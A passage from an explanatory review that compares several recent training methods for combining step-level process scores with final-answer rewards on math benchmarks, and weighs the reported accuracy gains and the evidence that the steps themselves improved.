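Several recent methods use step scores but limit how far those scores can override the final answer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare each wrong solution with the other wrong solutions to the same problem. In the example with the four numbers, the wrong solutions in the group had an average process score of 0.643, so the fluent wrong solution received a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093 instead of 0.736. Right solutions keep their full process score, so among them, those with better-rated steps still earn more.

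With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored 74.9% on the MATH sample, compared with 68.4% for outcome-only training with the same number of solutions per problem. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%, slightly below outcome-only training. So the same step scores helped or hurt depending on how the researchers combined them with the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method did best on three of the six test sets, but on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, it scored 57% while the best outcome-only model scored 66%.

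Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every sampled answer is wrong and the outcome reward therefore provides no training signal. They report gains of about 20% for their smaller model and 12% for their larger one. These are averages of relative improvements, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on one small test counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

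This rule keeps bad step scores from reducing accuracy, but it doesn't penalize wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In the four-solution example, two of the answers are right, so the method doesn't use the step scores, and B gets the same +1 as A. The step scores would also go unused if all four answers were right.

Xie and colleagues address those steps by giving different parts of a solution different advantages. An AI judge ties each item on a checklist to a step. The method compares that step's score with those of the same-numbered step in other solutions, then adds the result to the advantage for that step's tokens only. If a wrong step in solution B scored 1.5 standard deviations below average, its tokens would get an advantage of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a step with an average score would keep its +1.

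Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% on six mathematics tests when trained with checklist scores for individual steps. It averaged 69.0% when the same kind of checklist was used to score the whole solution, and 67.3% with outcome-only training under otherwise matching settings. Both checklist methods benefited from checklists written by GPT-5, so the 3.5-point difference between them is better evidence that scoring individual steps helps than the 5.2-point difference from outcome-only training.

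The evidence that the steps themselves improved is much weaker. On 30 competition problems, the step-trained model got 14 right answers, all with entirely correct steps. The model trained on a score for the whole solution got 12, and 10 of those had entirely correct steps. But all 4 of the untrained model's right answers also had entirely correct steps, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on outcomes. *GRACE* did include one, so it is the better evidence that a step reward can improve the steps.
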